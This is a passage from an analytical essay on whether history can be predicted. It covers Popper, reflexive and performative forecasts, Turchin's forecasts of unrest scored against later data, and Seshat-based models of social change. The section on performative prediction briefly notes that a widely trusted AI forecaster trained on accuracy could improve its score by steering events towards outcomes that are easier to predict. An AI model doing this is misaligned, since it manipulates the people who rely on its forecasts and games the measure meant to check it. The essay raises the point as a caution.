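Asimov's assumption that stimuli are "fixed" is a separate problem. Climate forecasts work because the laws of physics don't change during the forecast period. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that what people know is equally important in history, and that it does change.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. His target was "historicism", the belief that history moves by laws towards a fixed end, with Marxism as the leading case. The argument depends mainly on the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. Popper found it convincing in itself that we "cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow",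 because whoever could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He also claimed a stricter proof, published later, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* finds a fallacy in the shorter version of Popper's argument. If "future knowledge" is defined as what nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it now, but it does not follow that there will be any such knowledge. Similarly, students do not know the answers to questions they cannot answer, but an exam may contain no such questions. The logic seems right, but it does little to help the historicist, since the same essay grants that the past is full of discoveries no one anticipated and that the future probably will be too. Popper's claim is better taken as a very well supported generalisation than as the strict proof he offered. Unpredictability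 is also a matter of degree, since some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without any idea of how to build a set.

Popper's argument against predicting history is narrower than its fame suggests. In a passage quoted in naimisha_forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he applies his refutation to historical developments only so far as they may be "influenced by the growth of our knowledge", and he accepts that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. Many forecasts are therefore exempt. Everyone who will be forty in 2060 is already alive, so a forecast of their number depends mostly on death rates and hardly at all on inventions. The price of energy in 2060 depends far more on inventions, so Popper's argument does apply to it.

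Popper's second argument, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is that astronomers' ability to predict eclipses does not show that a science of society could predict revolutions. Natural science, he argued, mostly yields predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". (Popper called these conditional, but in the terms used above, laws of this kind support causal forecasts, because they hold whether X happens by accident or by somebody's decision.) To date an eclipse, astronomers combine such laws with the present positions of the sun, earth and moon. They can do this over long periods only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and a society is none of those things. Historicists mistake trends for laws of history, and a trend can reverse as soon as the conditions behind it change.

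Turchin's reply usefully shifts the question from forecasting the future to testing theories, which is the main purpose of prediction in science. The data for such tests can come from the past. Suppose one theory implies that some quantity was rising in a past society, another implies that it was falling, and nobody yet knows which is right. Historians can check the archives. This is an out-of-sample test, which scores a theory on data not used to build it. Enough such tests would make history a science in the ordinary sense, but they would not let historians forecast the next century, and Turchin does not claim that they would.

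Popper's remark about machines applies directly to AI. A fast computer can predict the output of a slower one by running the same calculation first, so an AI system might foresee discoveries that human scientists would otherwise have made decades later. Those discoveries would then be present knowledge, and the society that has them would include the AI system, which cannot foresee its own next results. If AI speeds up the growth of knowledge, Popper's argument will apply to more of the future, and forecasts that hold technology constant will go out of date sooner.

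### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Asimov kept his fictional public ignorant of the forecasts to avoid reflexivity, in which people react to a forecast and so affect the events it describes. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reflexivity made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong (recounted in *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). For example, a traffic service that predicts an empty road will help to fill it. But reactions can also support a forecast. If a video site predicts that a viewer will like a film and therefore displays it prominently, the viewer becomes more likely to watch it.

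Turchin thinks Asimov's worry is overdone because most people don't care at all what a scientist predicts. That is a reasonable view of an obscure professor's forecasts, but not of forecasts from an AI system that a finance ministry acted on daily.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper that year, showed that reflexivity does not in principle rule out correct public forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices and distinguished private forecasts, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. Simon studied election forecasts. Suppose a forecaster announces that an event has probability q, and let R(q) be its probability after the announcement. The forecast is consistent if R(q) = q. On a graph of R(q) against q, with both axes running from 0 to 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal where R(q)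 = q and ends on or below it. If people's reaction is continuous, the curve has no jumps, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point is still correct after everyone has heard it.

Suppose an institute announces a probability q of riots in a city. The higher the figure, the more thoroughly the city prepares, so the true probability becomes 0.6 − 0.5q. If the institute announces 0, nobody prepares and the risk is 0.6. If it announces 0.6, the preparations reduce the risk to 0.3, and the forecast is badly wrong. But if it announces 0.4, which solves q = 0.6 − 0.5q, the risk is also 0.4 and the forecast is correct.

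Without the condition about jumps, a consistent forecast may not exist. Suppose the city calls in extra police only when the announced risk exceeds 0.5, and the risk is 0.2 with them and 0.7 without them. Any announcement up to 0.5 then produces a risk of 0.7, and any higher one produces a risk of 0.2, so no announcement matches the risk it produces. Failures can also arise in less artificial settings. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

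Even where a consistent forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and might never learn it. Palacio-Vera's own model doesn't require that knowledge. It divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. Where there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. Among trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. For example, depositors will run on a bank if the forecaster announces a run, but not if the forecaster announces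 that the bank is sound. Since the announcement determines the outcome, it is hard to say in what sense it is still a forecast.

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem because a model in use can change the data it is meant to predict. In *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that judges an applicant likely to default, so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy is to retrain the model repeatedly on the new data. In the riot example, that would mean announcing whatever the risk turned out to be last time, which gives 0.6, then 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and 0.4125, closing in on 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if the measure of error is smooth and suitably curved and the population does not react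 too strongly. For the riot forecast, the risk must change by less than the announcement does. If the reaction is steeper, say 0.8 − 1.2q with a floor at zero, a consistent forecast still exists at about 0.36, but with retraining from any other starting point, the forecasts swing more and more widely until they alternate between 0 and 0.8.

Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast "performatively stable" if retraining would leave it unchanged, but a stable forecast does not always have the best score. With the original reaction, announcing 0.4 gives an expected Brier score of 0.24. Announcing 0.425 makes the true risk 0.3875, so the forecast is wrong by nearly four points, but the expected score improves slightly, to 0.239, because events further from even odds are easier to predict. The gain is trivial here but grows with the forecaster's influence. If people trusted the institute so much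 that any probability it announced came true, it could get a perfect score by announcing either that riots were certain or that there would be none. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the general point that a predictor can reduce its errors either by learning how the world is or by steering it towards a state that is easier to predict. An accuracy score does not distinguish between the two, so there is reason to be cautious about training a widely trusted AI forecaster on accuracy alone.

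Some forecasts are meant to change the outcome they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it, where preventing the illness makes the prediction false. Turchin sees his own forecasts the same way, and would be happy to see policymakers prove a bleak one wrong.

### Steering with and without foresight

Xu and colleagues call prediction the bridge between explaining a system and intervening in it, and they expect interventions to fail when the theory behind them predicts badly. This holds when a planner works out the whole course of action in advance, but much less so for feedback control, which measures deviations from the goal and corrects them as they appear. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at twenty degrees without forecasting the weather.

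Suppose that, without intervention, some quantity drifts away from its target by a further 10% of the existing gap each year. A planner who sets the course once, with an error of one unit, will be off by about 117 units after fifty years. If a government instead measures the gap every year and acts to remove an amount equal to 60% of it, each year's gap will be half the previous one plus any new shocks. If no shock exceeds one unit, the gap can never settle above two units. The government therefore needs to forecast only how its action will change the gap over the next year, rather than over fifty, and only well enough to get the direction and rough size of the effect right.

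Popper recommended something close to this, which he called "piecemeal social engineering", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A government pursues one specific goal at a time, watches for unintended effects and corrects them, because nobody can know what the future will be like. Popper thought that large-scale planning to a blueprint fails because it requires knowledge that planners don't have. He also argued that correction depends on citizens being free to point out that a policy has gone wrong.

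Feedback also has requirements, and the one societies most often fail to meet is prompt measurement. If the government in the example acts on figures that are three years old, the same 60% correction produces swings that grow by about 8% a year, because the government keeps pushing after the gap has closed. A gentler correction would help, but shocks would last longer. Some parts of a society's course involve delays much longer than three years. The number of people entering the workforce depends on births about twenty years earlier, so a government that waits for a shortage of young workers before trying to raise the birth rate won't see the first results for another two decades. To act in time, it needs a forecast.

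## Turchin's 2010 forecast of unrest in the United States

Early in 2010, the journal *Nature* asked scientists to forecast the next ten years. Peter Turchin answered that "growing instability" was likely in America and western Europe. In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) recalls that audiences at his talks on older societies always wanted to know where their own society was in the cycle. Around 2006 he began to collect American data, and the results scared him. After the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, riots spread across American cities, and people asked Turchin how he had known.

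Turchin published his forecast in advance and derived it from an explicit theory, which few people who forecast the fate of a whole society have done. Enough time has now passed to score it, but whether he predicted the unrest is less clear than it may seem.

### From wages to political stress

Structural-demographic theory holds that falling living standards, competition among elites and weak state finances build pressure for political violence. Jack Goldstone proposed it in 1991 after studying the English Civil War and other early modern revolutions, and Turchin, Andrey Korotayev and others developed it. They compare revolutions to earthquakes because the pressure builds slowly and analysts can measure it, but the trigger, such as a police killing, is nearly impossible to predict.

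The process starts when plentiful workers cause wages to lag behind output per head, and the difference goes to employers and owners. More people can then grow rich or train for the top professions, so the elite expands. Eventually the elite and those trying to join it outnumber the available posts and fortunes, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Some of those who miss out form a "counter-elite" and turn against the established elite. If the state is also deep in debt and has little public trust, it struggles to cope, and the resulting unrest in turn affects wages, elites and the state.

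Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give the version of the model that Turchin applied to the United States. Its output, the political stress indicator, is a product:

stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress.

The three factors are:

mass mobilisation potential = (1/w) × (urban share of population) × (share aged 20 to 29)

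elite mobilisation potential = (1/ε) × (e/s)

state fiscal distress = (national debt/GDP) × (1 − T).

Here w is the relative wage (a worker's wage divided by GDP per head), and ε is the average elite income divided by GDP per head. The elite share of the population is e, and the share employed by the government, which stands for the supply of official posts, is s. T is the proportion of people who trust the government. Data on wages, debt, city dwellers and young adults come from official or historical statistics, and data on trust come from Pew surveys that began in 1958.

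No statistical office counts elites. Turchin instead calculates their numbers from wages, using the equation

de/dt = μ(w₀ − w)/w,

in which w₀ is the wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it, and μ sets how fast its numbers respond. Elite income follows by subtraction. If a proportion λ of the population works, workers receive a share λw of GDP and elites divide the rest, so ε = (1 − λw)/e. The elite factor is therefore largely a transformation of the wage series, with constants that Turchin estimated from the data, and the three pressures are less independent than they sound.

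An imaginary country shows how the parts interact. Half its people work, the relative wage is 1, and elites are 2% of the population, so the elites share half of GDP and ε = 0.5/0.02 = 25. If the relative wage drops to 0.8 and stays there, mass mobilisation potential rises by a quarter. But the elites then share 60% of GDP, so ε rises to 30 and elite mobilisation potential falls by a sixth. Total stress rises by only 4% (1.25 × 0.83 = 1.04).

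With w₀ = 1 and μ = 0.002, the elite share grows by 0.05 percentage points a year and reaches 4% after forty years. By then ε has fallen to 15, and elite mobilisation potential is 3.3 times its original level. If debt has also doubled from 30% to 60% of GDP and distrust has risen from 40% to 60%, fiscal distress has tripled. The indicator is then 1.25 × 3.33 × 3 = 12.5 times its original level, although no single input has more than doubled.

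This delay might allow a forecast a decade or more ahead. It also makes the pressure hard to relieve. If the country now restored the relative wage to 1, twice as many elites would share a smaller surplus, and elite mobilisation potential would rise further, to four times its original level. The gain for workers would barely offset this. Turchin and Korotayev therefore hold that better living standards do not end a period of instability until elite overproduction is also reversed.

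However, the indicator has no natural unit, so a twelvefold rise does not translate into a number of riots. Turchin and Korotayev rely on its past correlation with unrest. In 2010 the indicator could support a forecast of whether unrest would rise or fall, but not by how much.

### The verdict of 2020

For their retrospective, Turchin and Korotayev used two series from the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive. One counts peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people, and the other counts riots in which more than 100 people use force. In the United States, both peaked in the late 1960s, stayed low until 2010, and then rose about tenfold. Britain, France, Italy and Spain showed the same rise after 2010. Turchin and Korotayev left out Germany because its unification complicates the series. Their data stopped in 2018 and they finished the analysis in January 2020, so the pandemic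 and the Floyd protests did not affect the score.

Their best argument is that the forecast went against the trend in 2010. Violent unrest in these countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, and Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, published in 2011, argued that violence had fallen in both the long and the short run. Anyone who extended the trend would have forecast less unrest. Suppose Turchin's "likely" meant 80% and someone following the trend would have put the chance of rising unrest at 20%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.04 and 0.64, a very clear win for Turchin.

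But this is one question, and a coin toss had an even chance of getting it right. If the forecast had given the outcome an 80% probability, being right would shift the odds in its favor over a coin toss by a factor of only 1.6. The forecast was also too vague to test well. It named no measure of instability, no amount and no probability, so almost any noticeable increase could have counted as a success. In the United States after 2010, peaceful demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots, whereas riots had dominated the 1960s wave. Riots did increase after 2010, but the decade supports a theory of political violence less than it would have if most of the unrest had been riots.

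Counting the years since the last period of violence would have predicted the unrest of the 2010s about as well as the model did. Turchin and Korotayev write that peaceful spells of 25 to 50 years are very common in history, and that a violent phase followed in every case researchers have studied in detail. If all lengths in that range are equally likely, a country thirty years into a peaceful spell has a 50% chance of seeing it end within ten years. For a country forty years in, like the United States in 2010, that chance is 100%. Turchin and Korotayev insist that forecasters should measure the pressures rather than count the years. They may be right, but both methods predict unrest in the 2010s, so that decade cannot show that the indicator adds anything.

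The European results support the forecast less than the number of countries suggests. Only the forecast for the United States rested on a fully worked model. Other researchers did not publish the British model until 2017, and France, Italy and Spain had none. Turchin and Korotayev call the five countries' paths after 2010 "remarkably similar", which is odd if each was responding to its own slow build-up of domestic pressure. A shared shock, such as the financial crisis of 2008 or the spread of smartphones, would explain the timing more simply. Turchin and Korotayev concede that modern countries are not fully independent cases, and that the indicator omits foreign interference, jumps in food prices and revolutions in neighbouring countries, but they test none of these as rival explanations. They also checked the archive against Turchin's own database of American violence and found similar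 broad trends. That comparison ends in 2010, so it cannot show whether the jump afterwards partly reflects a change in how newspapers or compilers recorded protest.

### How much the cycles can absorb

*Nature* had room for only a few lines, and Turchin published the details of the model in 2013. Readers of the original forecast could not have recomputed it, and some thought it was based on something other than the model. *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, a Lexington Institute commentary on the letter, describes its argument as based on a predictable 50-year cycle. Turchin and Korotayev evaluate the forecast as based on the stress indicator alone, and treat the cycle as a separate process that happened to point the same way.

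Turchin (2012), in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, found the cycle in a database of 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and similar events. It was one of two main oscillations, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970; the other was a very long "secular" wave. Two consecutive peaks determine the length and timing of a regular cycle, so those of 1870 and 1920 imply others in 1820, 1970 and 2020. Unrest did peak around 1970, but not around 1820. Turchin and Korotayev suggest that favourable structural conditions suppressed the 1820 peak.

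That is possible, but it means the theory can fit either a violent decade or a quiet one, because one of its two cycles may or may not cancel the other. Turchin (2025), in *The Structural-Demographic State of America*, describes the structural variables as worsening together from 1975 to 2015. The wave of unrest around 1970 came before that decline, and good conditions did not suppress it.

The secular wave is even less precisely defined. Turchin and Korotayev give it a period of roughly two to three centuries, while Overcoming Bias' *USA Beware 2020*, an early outside reading of the forecast, describes a 150-year wave that peaks in America in the decades around 2040. It also notes that Turchin had found the 50-year cycle in Roman and French history but not in Chinese. It concluded that the evidence should mildly raise one's expectation of trouble around 2020, which still seems about right.

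The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that the American record contains only one and a half secular cycles. Turchin replies in *Why Theory Is Important* that he derived his predictions from older societies and then tried them on the United States, which makes it an out-of-sample test. He also denies picking convenient data, arguing that the theory determines which variables matter. The theory does limit the choice, but each variable has several possible proxies, or measurable stand-ins, and his 2016 book used about forty in all.

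### A forecast that could fail

In January 2017, after critics had asked for numbers, Turchin made the forecast much more exact. *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s* set two thresholds for the United States over a five-year period: more than 100 deadly events and more than five deaths per million people. If violence did not exceed them by 2025, he wrote, "then SDT is wrong", referring to his structural-demographic theory. He added that the test would not apply if Congress took his advice, since a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The test was clear but perhaps not very demanding. A reader, Mike Alexander, estimated in the comments that rampage killings alone were already running at about 70 every five years.

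In *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, Turchin (2026) declares the prediction fulfilled because the latest five-year count had just passed 100. The post does not mention the threshold for deaths, which is about 1,700 in a country of some 335 million people. Turchin's event list is now the *US Political Violence Database* in Seshat, a historical databank he helped to found. It records 348 deaths for 2020–2024, or about one per million, so the theory failed by the standard he set in 2017.

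Turchin had given two reasons in advance for treating the death count with caution. Doctors now save many gunshot victims who would once have died, and a few very large events dominate the totals, so a five-year period without one will look mild. Both points are fair, but the shortfall is so large that medicine alone could explain it only if doctors had saved about four in five people who would otherwise have died.

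The list has 101 events for 2020–2024, only narrowly passing 100, and two shootings, in Springfield, Missouri, and Jacksonville, Florida, seem to appear twice under neighbouring dates. Without the repeats, the total is 99. The compilers describe the list as unfinished and invite suggestions, so the total may well pass 100 again.

A comparison with the previous five years raises a bigger doubt. Seshat lists 57 events for 2015–2019, so the number has risen by more than three-quarters:

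| | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 57 | 101 |
| Events with one death | 4 | 40 |
| Events with three or more deaths | 51 | 54 |
| Total deaths | 428 | 348 |

Almost all the growth is in events with a single death. The compilers took 65 of the 101 recent events from ACLED, a project that logs political violence, and none of the earlier 57. Adding a source that records small incidents could produce much of this pattern even if the amount of violence had not changed, although any list would have included some of the ACLED events, such as the 2022 school massacre in Uvalde, Texas.

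Most of this violence is also not the kind the theory is about. Turchin and Korotayev say the theory is meant to explain collective violence within states, not homicide. Only eight of the 101 events are riots, and 84 are classed as "terrorism", which the database defines broadly enough to include attacks by one person on schools and workplaces. Turchin acknowledges that individuals dominate the present wave and has looked for reasons, but even a good explanation found after the result cannot count as part of the prediction.

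Others who measure American political violence disagree about whether it is rising, largely because they count different things. Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* includes only people who killed for a clear political, religious or social goal, and finds no increase between 1975 and 2025. Excluding the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Oklahoma City bombing, it counts 430 murders in 51 years, or about eight a year, compared with about seventy a year on Turchin's list for 2020–2024. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) includes plots the authorities foiled, and finds 74 attacks and plots in 2025, 27% more than the year before. On Turchin's own list, assassinations support his forecast better than the total does. Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* notes that the list's seven assassinations in 2020–2024 exceed the peak of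 the 1960s, though they are only half as many as in the late 1860s.

So Turchin's 2010 forecast came true in the loose form in which he made it, while his stricter 2017 version missed one threshold by a wide margin and met the other only doubtfully. Turchin also scored both forecasts, using a database he had created for the second.

### What historians object to

Bret Devereaux, a historian of Rome, attacks the whole approach in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021). He argues that models of gases or beetle populations work because molecules and beetles are interchangeable, and people are not. His example is Temujin, who became Chinggis Khan. The steppe had offered roughly the same conditions for some two thousand years without producing a conqueror on that scale. Temujin's nearest rival, Jamukha, was committed to the old clan hierarchy and would not have promoted men on merit, so he could not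 have built the same empire. If Jamukha had won, the same conditions would have had vastly different consequences for Asia and Europe.

This objection is strong against forecasts of centuries of history but weaker against a claim that riots will increase within ten years, because the increase does not depend on who leads them. The objection matters again when forecasting what follows the riots, since the same level of unrest could end in reform, repression or civil war depending on who is in charge.

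Devereaux also objects that Roman records are too poor for anyone to measure a modest growth in the elite. Estimates of the population of Roman Italy range from about five million to three or four times that, and the only figure for the size of Rome's top census class is from 225 BC and may be wrong. He suspects that researchers who find elite overproduction in these records have assumed it beforehand.

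In *On Testing Theories in History*, Turchin responds to a later criticism from Devereaux by saying that his main test has been the United States since 1789, not the ancient world. He values what historians do and sees testing theories as a separate job. This is a reasonable answer about Rome, but it fits poorly with his answer to Alexander, in which he defended the short American record by saying that the theory had already come from older societies. He is now defending the thin records of those societies by pointing to America. The argument is not simply circular, because England and France left better records than Rome, but each defense relies on the other being stronger than it is.

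Another weakness of the historical tests is that nearly all of the roughly twenty detailed studies Turchin and Korotayev list concern crises, from the fall of the Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. These studies can show that pressure was high before revolutions, but to learn how often pressure is high and no revolution comes, researchers would need to study calm periods just as carefully. Historians might be the best people to do this, but in *Toward a New Universal History?*, Scheidel (2026) finds from citations that academic historians remain detached from this kind of work.

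### A rival forecast of fiscal strain

*Using AI to model future societal instability*, a 2025 paper by Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, also attributes political instability to slow structural pressures, but identifies the main source as public finances rather than elites. As populations age, governments must pay for more pensions and health care while fewer workers pay tax. Governments are likely to lose capacity gradually and face growing political tension, which they can ease, rather than break down suddenly.

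They compare the United States, Sweden, India and China. United Nations projections show the share of China's population aged 15 to 64 falling by about 15 percentage points from its 2010 peak to 2050, compared with about four points in the United States and two in Sweden and India. They therefore expect a fiscal crisis in China, a need for more tax revenue in India, and stability in Sweden and probably the United States. They also use Turchin's theory to question his choice of country. If surplus graduates cause crises, China should be in great danger, because the proportion of Chinese adults with higher education is rising steeply.

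The population figures are solid, since most of the workers of 2045 are already alive. The fiscal projection is much weaker. Zeng and colleagues extend the last three years of data in a straight line to 2050, and they acknowledge that the lines are roughly flat. Their prediction of a crisis in China therefore comes from their reasoning about ageing, not from the projection. As a check, they gave their data to the AI model Claude in December 2023 and asked it for forecasts, which they judged to overlap with their own. Claude forecast that Chinese revenue would fall from 26% to 23% of GDP by 2050 and that spending would fall from 35% to 31%. The deficit would then shrink slightly, from nine points to eight, which gives little support to a prediction of fiscal crisis.

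The two theories could both be right, because they forecast different things. Zeng and colleagues do not regard Donald Trump's presidency or European populism as a crisis, while Turchin sees them as symptoms of one. The rival forecast cannot be scored yet because it covers 2029 to 2050. Zeng and colleagues sensibly suggest that researchers with competing theories register their predictions in advance and enter them in forecasting tournaments.

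### Knowing who is at risk and knowing when

Forecasters who work over shorter periods have had more outcomes to learn from. Goldstone was lead author of the 2010 model of the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government. The model used a few variables, chiefly the type of regime, but also infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and official discrimination. It distinguished countries that would have an outbreak of instability from those that would not, two years ahead and with more than 80% accuracy.

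Such a model can't reliably predict when a country will have an outbreak, because outbreaks are very rare. Suppose that four of 160 countries will have one in the next two years, and that the model correctly classifies 80% of those four and 80% of the rest. It will flag about three of the four, along with 31 of the 156 that stay calm, so roughly one warning in eleven will be right. A flagged country is nearly four times as likely as the average country to have an outbreak, which is useful to an aid agency or an embassy, but its government would still be wrong to expect one.

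*Candidacy and Trigger* (Sestak, 2026) compares 29 collapses (coups, revolutions, currency crises and the break-up of states) with 60 periods of stability. Given one collapse and one stable period chosen at random, Sestak's classifier assigns the higher risk to the collapse 91% of the time. Much of the difference is visible ten years before a collapse, and a further change appears three to five years before. Sestak's theory says that inequality drives collapse, but none of the five equations he used to predict how inequality would change in each country did better on new data than guessing the average. He concludes that structural conditions show which countries are at risk, while shocks from outside the model determine when they collapse.

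The 91% figure is inflated because all 60 stable periods come from twelve countries that Sestak chose for their stability, and from years that exclude the 2008 crash and the pandemic. It is easier to distinguish Syria in 2011 from such countries than from other fragile states that survived. However, Sestak has registered a list of the twenty countries most at risk and the twenty least at risk, to be scored between 2026 and 2036.

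His conclusion fits the distinction between pressure and triggers. It also fits what Turchin (2020) wrote six days into the unrest of 2020, that the wave could subside the next day or escalate. The 2010 forecast fell between identifying pressure and predicting a trigger, since it claimed that pressure would produce unrest within a particular decade. One country in one decade cannot establish whether the theory can time events even that coarsely, but more cases might. Turchin's team is now building models of twelve present-day states and plans to publish forecasts from them. In *Empirically Testing and Refining Structural Demographic Theory*, Turchin and Hoyer (2023) expect the theory "to fail in many ways" under such testing, and want to learn from the errors.

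A government could make good use of a risk estimate without a date, much as a city in an earthquake zone enforces its building code without knowing when the next earthquake will come. But it would need to know which measures reduce the risk, and this is the least tested part of the theory. Because the formula multiplies its components, it implies that halving the national debt relative to GDP would relieve as much stress as halving public distrust. No one has shown that either would prevent riots. Turchin wrote in 2017 that predicting what our interventions will do matters more than predicting the future, but the stress indicator has so far been tested only as a forecast.

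## The Seshat databank and the direction of history

Turchin developed his theory of unrest by studying older societies, and many measurements of those societies are now in the Seshat databank, founded in 2011. If societies have something like a climate, it should appear in Seshat as a direction of change that many of them share over thousands of years, whoever ruled them. Research in this field relies a lot on this one source. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) found 127 works in the field, 30% of which engage with Seshat.

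### How historians' knowledge becomes data

For each region in Seshat, such as Latium, the area around Rome, researchers establish which state or community controlled it in each century and then record what that polity was like. Some entries are numbers, such as the population of the largest settlement. Others record whether the polity had traits such as coins, a written legal code or full-time officials. Coders can mark each trait as present, absent, inferred present, inferred absent or unknown, and specialists in the period advise them.

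This method gives each region the traits of whoever ruled it. In 100 CE Rome ruled five Seshat regions (Latium, Upper Egypt, Crete, Galilee and the Paris Basin), so a single empire can appear in the data five times.

In 2018 Turchin and colleagues used Seshat to compare 414 societies from 30 regions. They combined 51 variables into nine measures, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and money. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the nine measures that captured the most variation between societies. This sum captured about three-quarters of the variation, and they concluded that social complexity has one main dimension. With nine measures, that result implies a correlation of roughly 0.74 between a typical pair. Someone who knows only a state's population can therefore guess fairly well whether it had officials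 and coins, although there are exceptions, such as the Inca empire, which governed millions of people without writing.

This result depends partly on the choice of variables. Population, territory and the size of the capital all measure size, so they would be correlated even if the other variables were not. Other researchers have found more structure in similar data. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, sorted 271 Seshat societies into clusters and found two broad types with five subtypes, whereas a single smooth scale would suggest no clear break. Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, found that societies mostly grew in size first, then improved how they handled information, and only then grew much larger.

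None of this yet shows that history has a direction, because traits can go together whether societies are rising or falling. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, a review of work on institutional change, reports that increases in complexity seem to be more common than decreases, but many societies shrank or went through several cycles of expansion and collapse.

### Drift and scatter

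Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling hidden features of social evolution by inferring Langevin dynamics from data*, try to measure the direction and the exceptions together. They treat a society as a point on a map whose axes are measurable conditions, and they assume that its position x changes according to

dx = F(x)dt + √(2D(x))dW.

The first term is the drift, where F(x) is the average speed and direction of change for societies at position x and dt is a short stretch of time. The second term is the scatter, where dW is a random push, equally likely to go either way, and D(x) sets how strong the pushes are at that position. The equation depends only on a society's present position, so two societies at the same point have the same prospects under it, however they got there.

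Over long periods, the direction of change can become easier to predict while the complexity of any one society becomes harder to predict. Suppose complexity drifts upwards by 0.1 units a century, and random pushes add a standard deviation of 0.2 units over the same time. After one century, a society has a 69% chance of being more complex than before. Drift grows in proportion to time, but scatter grows only with its square root because the pushes partly cancel. After 25 centuries, the expected rise is 2.5 units and the standard deviation is 1 unit, so the chance of a rise is above 99%. But the band that contains about two-thirds of societies has widened from 0.4 units to 2.

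Bae and colleagues applied the equation to two sets of societies. The historical set covers 25 Seshat regions from 3800 BCE to 1800 CE, and its axes are social scale and what they call computation. Computation combines 44 variables on government, infrastructure, information and money into a measure of how well a polity could process information and coordinate people. The modern set covers 148 countries and territories from 1992 to 2022, with axes for democracy, inequality and GDP per head. They estimate the drift by averaging the steps that societies took from similar positions, and the scatter by averaging the squares of those steps. Neural networks fill in smooth values across the map.

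Societies have broadly drifted towards larger scale and greater computation. Over a single century, however, scatter generally outweighs this drift, as in the example above. The data may exaggerate the imbalance, because Seshat's observations are at least a century apart. According to an earlier version of the study, observations taken far apart in time make drift look weaker and scatter look stronger than they are.

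Among modern countries, the pattern depends on wealth. Low- and middle-income countries drift mostly towards one region of the map. High-income countries drift towards two regions, one more democratic than the other. Between those two regions, the drift is weak and the scatter is large, mainly along the democracy axis.

Bae and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulated paths each from the positions of Latium in 700 BCE and the United States in 1992. The American paths spread widely along the democracy axis and ended in several parts of the map instead of clustering tightly around the democratic one. This isn't a forecast of American democracy, because the equation contains nothing about American institutions, and a simulated United States can move towards the less democratic group only because other rich countries have been near it. The earlier version concedes that one might well object to applying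 the same rules to China and the Netherlands.

The drift also supports only conditional forecasts, and not the causal ones that a government would need in order to choose a policy.

### The improbable rise of Rome

Bae and colleagues use the same equation to identify which real changes were unusual. For each observed step, they calculate the probability that the drift and scatter would produce one at least as extreme. They convert this probability to a score, where 1 means one in ten, 2 means one in a hundred, and so on. They also check whether the society had returned to a likely path by the next observation.

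In Latium, the steps around 500 BCE, 100 BCE, the turn of the era and 600 CE all score 2 or more. The step around 100 BCE is a sudden growth in scale, and the one at the turn of the era is a leap in computation. Together they match the transition from the late Republic to the early Empire. The broad tendency towards larger and better-organised states therefore did not make the Roman Empire likely. Someone who knew that tendency perfectly in 200 BCE could have predicted that large states would probably become more common, but not that Latium would rule one.

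Among modern countries, South Korea has a peak in 1998, the year after the Asian financial crisis broke out and the year the opposition first took power. The United States has one in 2017, when its democracy measure fell. Such coincidences are easy to find afterwards. The modern data contain about 4,400 yearly steps, so about 44 would score 2 or more by chance even if the equation were exactly right. Bae and colleagues therefore treat a high score as a reason for historians to look more closely, and say it does not identify a cause.

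Latium's four peaks are harder to attribute to chance, since the expected average over at most 25 or so steps is only 0.25 peaks. Either Latium's history was exceptional, or the equation's random shocks are too small for a world in which conquest can double a state's size within a generation. If the shocks are too small, the simulated paths understate how far a society can be pushed off its course.

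Bae and colleagues look for an overall direction by comparing the probability of each step with the probability of the same step in reverse. Twelve regions have enough data for a comparison. In all but one, the Middle Yellow River Valley in China, the ordinary steps (those scoring below 2) ran on balance in the favoured direction. The unusual steps did not consistently run that way. In Latium they ran so strongly the other way that they almost cancelled the ordinary ones, leaving hardly any net direction over more than two thousand years.

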